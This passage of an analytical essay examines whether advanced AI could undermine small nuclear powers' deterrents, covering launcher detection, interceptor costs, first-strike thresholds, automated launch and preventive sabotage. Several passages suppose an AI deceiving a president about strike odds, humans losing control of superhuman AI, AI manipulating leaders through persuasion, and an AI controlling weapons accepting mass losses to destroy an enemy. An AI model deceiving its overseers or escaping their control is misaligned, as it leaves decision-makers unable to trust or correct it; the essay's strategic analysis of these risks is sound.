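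Governments may have secret systems that do better. A hidden advance is most likely in the analysis of satellite pictures, because the data already exist and outsiders would not see the work.

### Tens of weapons instead of hundreds

Pimpale largely leaves out the smaller nuclear powers and says the same tactics would mostly work against them. But an attacker's odds depend on the size of the arsenal. If it has a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher, its chance of finding all of them is 90 per cent for ten launchers, 55 per cent for 60 and 13 per cent for 200. Improvements in AI would therefore threaten a small force well before a large one.

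The size of the arsenal matters even more for missile defence, because a rich country can afford to spend far more on interceptors than its adversary spends on missiles if the adversary has very few. The table below shows the cost of the about 32,000 orbiting interceptors needed against 20 Hwasong-18s fired together, and of ten times as many against 200.

| Price of each interceptor | Cost against 20 missiles | Cost against 200 missiles |
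|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million | $320 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| $1 million | $32 billion | $320 billion |
| $100,000 | $3.2 billion | $32 billion |

The middle row uses the tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts. At that price, the interceptors for 20 missiles would cost less than a fifth of the official estimate for Golden Dome, not counting yearly replacements. The United States would spend $1.6 billion to counter each $1 million missile, but it could afford to do so for 20 missiles. The weaker state could offset the whole investment by building another 20 missiles for $20 million, if it had the factories and fissile material.

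These interceptors would give much less protection to an ally near the attacker, since shorter-range missiles burn out sooner and leave less time to reach them. Winter-Levy also notes that even a perfect missile defence would not stop a weapon delivered by undersea drone or hidden in the country beforehand by agents. Such methods are slow and uncertain, but a state that needs only one explosion might still rely on them.

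The three-way calculation above doesn't apply to North Korea, because an attacker that learned to find its mobile missiles would have solved most of the problem. Britain also depends on a single way of hiding, but its submarine hides in the open Atlantic. A better image-recognition program could expose many of North Korea's launchers without making the British submarine easier to find.

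## How might leaders act if AI put a small arsenal at risk?

If an AI system located every launcher in North Korea, an American president would still have to decide whether to attack. Kennedy had a similar choice in 1961 and waited. Where small forces seem to have deterred a stronger state, its leaders doubted they could destroy every weapon and dreaded losing even one city. The weaker side also had time to improve its protection before its opponent got much better at attacking. Superhuman AI could weaken all three restraints, though probably not equally.

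### Would a president believe the estimate?

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI knew, with 100 per cent certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Would he believe it, and would he be sure enough to launch a nuclear attack? The first-strike threshold, the value the prize must exceed for an attack to be worthwhile, roughly indicates how much his doubts would matter.

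Suppose the AI estimates a 99 per cent chance of destroying a small arsenal completely, but the president thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this estimate is unsound and the true figure is 50 per cent. The overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 94.1 per cent. If a failed strike would do 1,000 units of damage, the gain from a successful one has to be worth more than about 63 units to justify the attack, compared with about 10 if the president fully trusted the estimate.

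| Success rate the AI reports | President's doubt about the estimate | Overall chance of success | Prize must exceed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | none | 99% | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 98.5% | 15 |
| 99% | 10% | 94.1% | 63 |
| 100% | 10% | 95% | 53 |

Even if the AI's estimate of success is 100 per cent, a president who sees a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong needs a prize of more than 50 to justify a strike. Past a certain point, his trust in the system matters more than any further improvement in its estimate.

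A president would have good reasons to be wary of relying on AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that methods of measuring AI capabilities are imprecise and that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced systems. They also warn that humans could lose control of AI far more capable than themselves. A president who shared that fear would have to ask both whether the system was mistaken and whether it was deceiving him.

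But leaders may also trust AI too much. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials may not recognise its limits, especially in a crisis, when they have little time and a flood of data. If a president puts his doubt at 1 per cent when it should be 10 per cent, he might attack for a prize worth 20 when he should require at least 63.

### What a record of accurate forecasts would prove

A long record of correct answers could reduce reasonable doubt. Suppose a sound system gets 99 per cent of test questions right and an unsound one gets only half. After ten correct answers in a row, the chance that the system is unsound falls from 10 per cent to about one in 8,000, and the threshold returns to about 10. The United States could run such tests by asking the AI to find American submarines at sea, or to predict where a North Korean launcher will appear for the next missile test.

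The system could still fail in an attack after passing these tests. It might find every launcher that North Korea takes out for exercises but miss three that have never left their tunnels. If an unreliable system would do as well on the tests as a reliable one, even a thousand correct answers would leave the 10 per cent doubt unchanged. A spy who knew about the tunnels would provide an independent check. A second AI trained on the same pictures would be less useful, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

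The attacker can't safely test some parts of the plan. Winter-Levy points out that trying out malware on an enemy's real command network could look like the start of an attack, so the attacker has to practise on a model of the network built from incomplete knowledge. A good record of finding launchers might convince a president that the AI can find them, but it wouldn't show whether an officer cut off from command would fire without orders. The president would still have to guess whether the whole operation would work.

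### A gradual lead or a sudden one

Even a well-founded estimate goes out of date when the weaker state changes its force. Winter-Levy argues that the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. Suppose the stronger state needs three years after gaining its lead to prepare a disarming strike. If the weaker state notices the lead after one year and takes another four to dig tunnels and build launchers, it will be exposed for two years. If the lead is in secret intelligence software and the weaker state takes three years to notice, it will be exposed for four years.

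*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that deterrence has survived because past progress was slow. Its author imagines that the United States had perfected the intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would then have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its force. The author expects AI to produce leaps of this size once it is improving itself and doing military research.

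*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) also argues that AI would have to advance very suddenly to give one state a decisive military advantage. If progress were gradual, rivals would see the danger coming and could interfere, and the technology would spread to them anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) adds that a decisive advantage may require a large lead. On an imaginary scale of AI capability, a state with a level 30 AI might overwhelm a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. The paper also doubts that a company could keep such a lead, because states can steal its models. It puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, on which only level five would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

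These arguments should reassure China more than North Korea. A country that steals an AI model still needs enough chips to run it and engineers who can turn its designs into better launchers. A poor country could therefore fall further behind every year, even if AI advanced smoothly and China kept up with the United States.

The stronger state may be slow too. Winter-Levy expects its armed forces to take much longer to use a breakthrough than researchers take to make it, because they have to test new systems, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse an operation with thousands of steps. The weaker state may protect itself by moving its weapons in that time, but only if it has noticed the danger.

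### Would leaders still fear losing a city?

A president who trusted the AI and saw a brief opportunity might still refuse to risk a city. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that AI could weaken this reluctance. A country can disperse its AI infrastructure and restore destroyed AIs from backups. The reader thinks an AI might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy was completely destroyed, since the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild.

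The essay's author largely agrees in a reply. Leaders who care mainly about the long term, or who can rebuild easily, would be willing to attack with a smaller lead. A democracy that cares about its citizens would want to be almost certain of winning with almost no losses. The author also fears that once machines do the work, governments will no longer need their people for economic or military strength, and leaders who are safe themselves may take more risks with other people's lives. The author thinks this is more likely to encourage reckless bargaining than deliberate nuclear war.

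In the threshold formula, automation would reduce the damage from a failed strike. A president who has a 10 per cent doubt about his AI needs a prize of 63 to justify a strike if the damage is 1,000. The damage would have to fall to about 160 to bring his threshold back to 10, so automation would have to remove more than four-fifths of the harm he sees in losing a city.

Automation seems unlikely to make leaders more willing to risk a small nuclear attack while people make the decision, because the dead can't be replaced the way factories and software can. Bundy was hardly thinking of lost production when he called a decision that would bring one hydrogen bomb on one of a country's own cities a "catastrophic blunder". Greater willingness is more plausible in a dictator who expects to survive in a bunker, or in an AI that controls the weapons. Automation could even make a country more sensitive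 to a small attack at first, because a few warheads could do enormous damage to an economy that depended on large data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) observes that most AI computing power is in such centres.

AI could weaken restraints besides fear of retaliation. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says this was partly because American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. Pimpale thinks that very accurate, low-yield weapons could cut a disarming strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that countries are willing to start. If leaders agreed with him, public opinion and conscience would do less to protect a small nuclear power.

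### Getting round the arsenal

A stronger state might also get what it wants without destroying any nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence in place. It might come from advanced drones, for example, or from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also let the state neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons, leaving those rivals at its mercy.

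The state under attack decides whether a non-nuclear attack warrants a nuclear response. A government that lost its electricity, banks and telephones in one night might fire its nuclear missiles because it believed it was about to fall. North Korean law already allows a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on the leadership.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, because it still cannot safely invade a nuclear power. But it could win more proxy wars. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over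 Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. North Korea would lose less, because it has few distant interests to defend.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less reassuring, because a state can lose its independence without being invaded. The paper suggests that the United States could push for Taiwan's independence by gradually building overwhelming conventional forces, using propaganda to persuade the Chinese elite that a war would end in an embarrassing defeat, and sabotaging Chinese industry in ways it could deny. It accepts that nobody can reliably predict which step would provoke a nuclear response, since this may depend on a leader's sense of honour or fear of being overthrown. An attacker would therefore need AI that could accurately simulate that leader or manipulate his decisions.

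The author tentatively expects superhuman persuasion to work very well on leaders who have no AI of their own. A leader with a trusted AI adviser would be harder to manipulate, because the adviser could point out false arguments. A small power may therefore need good AI to protect its leader's judgement as well as its missiles.

The essay argues that the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its weapons. Each improvement would make Washington less sure of success, which would give China time to make the next one. Russia has a huge and varied arsenal, but the author thinks it has almost no ability to compete in AI. Its economy and conventional forces could become obsolete, leaving the state as vulnerable to political collapse as the Soviet Union was. The smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to overcome,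 because they have fewer warheads and less varied forces, and most depend more on other countries. China, for instance, has leverage over North Korea through coal and food imports.

The verdict on small powers is too broad, because it groups Britain and France, which have quiet submarines and rich allies, with North Korea. The author may also overestimate how much power a country gains by outgrowing its rivals' economies. Suppose the American economy, now about fifteen times the size of Russia's, grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years while Russia's grew by 3 per cent. It would end up about 150 times as large. According to Winter-Levy, the American and South Korean economies together are already about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the two countries have had little success forcing its government to do what they want. Their wealth would threaten Kim more if it paid for the sensors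 and interceptors that could make his missiles useless.

### More weapons and faster launch

A weaker state that feared for its arsenal could respond in several ways. Nobody has measured the risks of these responses, so the ratings in the last column below are judgements based on how each response would work.

| Response | How it could help | Main weakness | Effect on the risk of accidental war |
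|---|---|---|---|
| More weapons | An attacker has to find and stop more of them | Cost and fissile material | Small increase: more weapons and crews to control |
| More varied weapons | One breakthrough no longer threatens the whole force | Slow and expensive for a poor state | Small increase, larger if the new weapons are hard to recall |
| Higher alert | Missiles can leave before they are destroyed | Very little time to check a warning | Large increase |
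| Delegated or automatic launch | Killing the leader does not stop retaliation | A false report could trigger it | Large increase |
| Its own or an ally's AI | Better hiding, warning and advice | Shortage of chips, or dependence on the ally | Small, unless AI takes part in launch decisions |
| Treaty | Limits the threat to the arsenal | The stronger state has little reason to sign | Decrease, if both sides can check compliance |
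| Sabotage or attack on AI projects | Delays the stronger state's lead | May come too late or fail | Large increase if the target misreads it or retaliates |

Building more weapons is the simplest response. Pimpale thinks it would work for a while, because the attacker would have to expand its own forces until it was confident again that it could disarm its opponent. After that, he expects the cost-exchange ratio to favour the attacker. Diversifying the arsenal may be a better investment if the attacker's breakthrough is narrow. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear state even if the attacker had superhuman AI.

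Raising the alert level is cheaper and quicker, but much more dangerous. Pimpale says missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, and that AI might find software flaws that could be used to confuse or delay a warning system. The weaker state would then have less time to decide and less reason to trust its sensors.

Alert forces could also provoke an attack by a president who fears being hit first. With a 10 per cent doubt about his AI, his strike has a 5.9 per cent chance of failing. Attacking therefore looks better than waiting if he thinks the weaker state is more than about 6 per cent likely to fire first and do as much damage as it would after a failed strike. Missiles that can launch within minutes might raise his estimate above that level. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire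 in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

### Retaliation without the leader

Goldstein and Salib think that if AI threatens nuclear deterrence, the world will be in grave danger whoever wins the AI race, because states will take extreme measures to keep their ability to retaliate. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. A government that feared assassination by AI-controlled drones might give this authority to more people. It might also build a "dead hand" system that would launch automatically unless someone cancelled it at regular intervals.

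Some nuclear states have already planned for the possibility that an attack destroys their leadership. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Winter-Levy says was designed to trigger retaliation if it judged that the leadership had been destroyed. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

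Automatic launch systems reduce the danger of an attack on the leadership but increase the danger of an accident. Suppose a state faces a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an attack that would kill its leaders and disarm it, and a 0.1 per cent chance of an accidental launch. If an automatic system removes the first risk but raises the second to 1 per cent, the total risk rises from about 0.6 to 1 per cent a year, and the chance of an accidental launch over twenty years rises from 2 to 18 per cent. Adopting the system makes sense only if the state thinks an attack is much more likely than this, as a frightened government well might.

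Goldstein and Salib also mention an even more desperate threat. A weaker state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons on its own territory and threaten to explode them all there, which might cause a nuclear winter, a severe disruption of the world's climate. Missile defences would be useless against this, but a few dozen warheads might not be enough to cause a nuclear winter. The threat is also hard to believe, because the state would be destroying itself first.

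Their argument works best if AI either breaks nuclear deterrence or leaves it intact. But AI might put North Korea's arsenal at risk while leaving Britain's and France's safe. The dangerous responses could also begin long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike, because governments act on what they fear an opponent can do.

### Using someone else's AI

A small power might not need the best AI to protect its arsenal. Decoys and netting are simple, and a modest AI system could help engineers test camouflage or look for weaknesses in a command network. The state could buy such a system, steal one or get one from an ally. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, Russia's prospects depend partly on whether a country such as China would supply it with chips and advanced models.

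Relying on an ally's system is risky because the ally could withdraw it during a crisis or use it to spy on the weapons. China might be willing to help North Korea hide its launchers but not to help it build a larger arsenal, which could draw China into a war. Letting a borrowed system influence launch decisions would be riskier still. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI short of superintelligence may overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and an opponent might learn how to deceive it.

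### Acting before the lead is complete

A state that expects to lose its deterrent may try to stop the stronger state's AI project first. Katzke and Futerman argue this from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. If the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and rival governments understand this, they will see the American project as a threat to their survival. They might then attack data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that were behind in the race regularly turned to direct military conflict.

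They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of such a war. Its rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could keep its progress secret, which would be hard because the projects need so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or its rivals could believe they had a good chance of winning, but this would require a dangerously close race.

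A small nuclear power has almost no chance of winning, so only ignorance or American secrecy would remove its motive to attack. But it has much less chance than China of destroying enough of the project. If North Korea fired a missile at an American data centre, it would risk the war that its arsenal is supposed to prevent, and the United States could continue the work elsewhere. Cyberattacks are a more realistic option. Hendrycks and colleagues describe actions ranging from spying and covert sabotage to open attacks on data centres, and predict that the threat of sabotage will deter states from seeking a monopoly. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Their theory is mainly about superpowers, which can do much more damage to each other's projects than a small state can.

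Pimpale thinks sabotaging a stronger state's AI project can work only if it happens early, because once the lead is large enough, the stronger state will already have trained the AI it needs. But early in the race, the weaker state can't be sure that the project will succeed or ever threaten its arsenal, so it would be risking war to prevent something that might not happen.

Other researchers think a preventive war is less likely than the logic of *The Manhattan Trap* suggests. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. According to a RAND paper on the same question, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the risk is highest if leaders expect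 AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Claims that the winner of the AGI race will dominate the world could therefore make war more likely, even if they are false.

### Treaties and promises of restraint

An agreement would be safer than sabotage or a hair-trigger alert, but the weaker state has little to offer in return. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He sees no reason for the leading state to accept limits that benefit only the other side, since past arms-control treaties worked when both sides faced similar burdens. North Korea could offer to limit its missiles or stop testing them, but that would mean giving up protection when it felt most exposed. The stronger state might still gain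 from a bargain that kept a frightened opponent from automating its arsenal.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to crush its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Adversaries would be very hard to convince if they were sure that the United States was about to gain that advantage and wanted to use it against them. If they were uncertain, modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China use mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to avoid conflict.

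A small nuclear power would also need a way to check that the stronger state was keeping its word. It could check a limit on interceptors in orbit by counting rocket launches, but a limit on intelligence software would be much harder to check. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret intelligence systems in the world, and the United States would be very unlikely to grant it.
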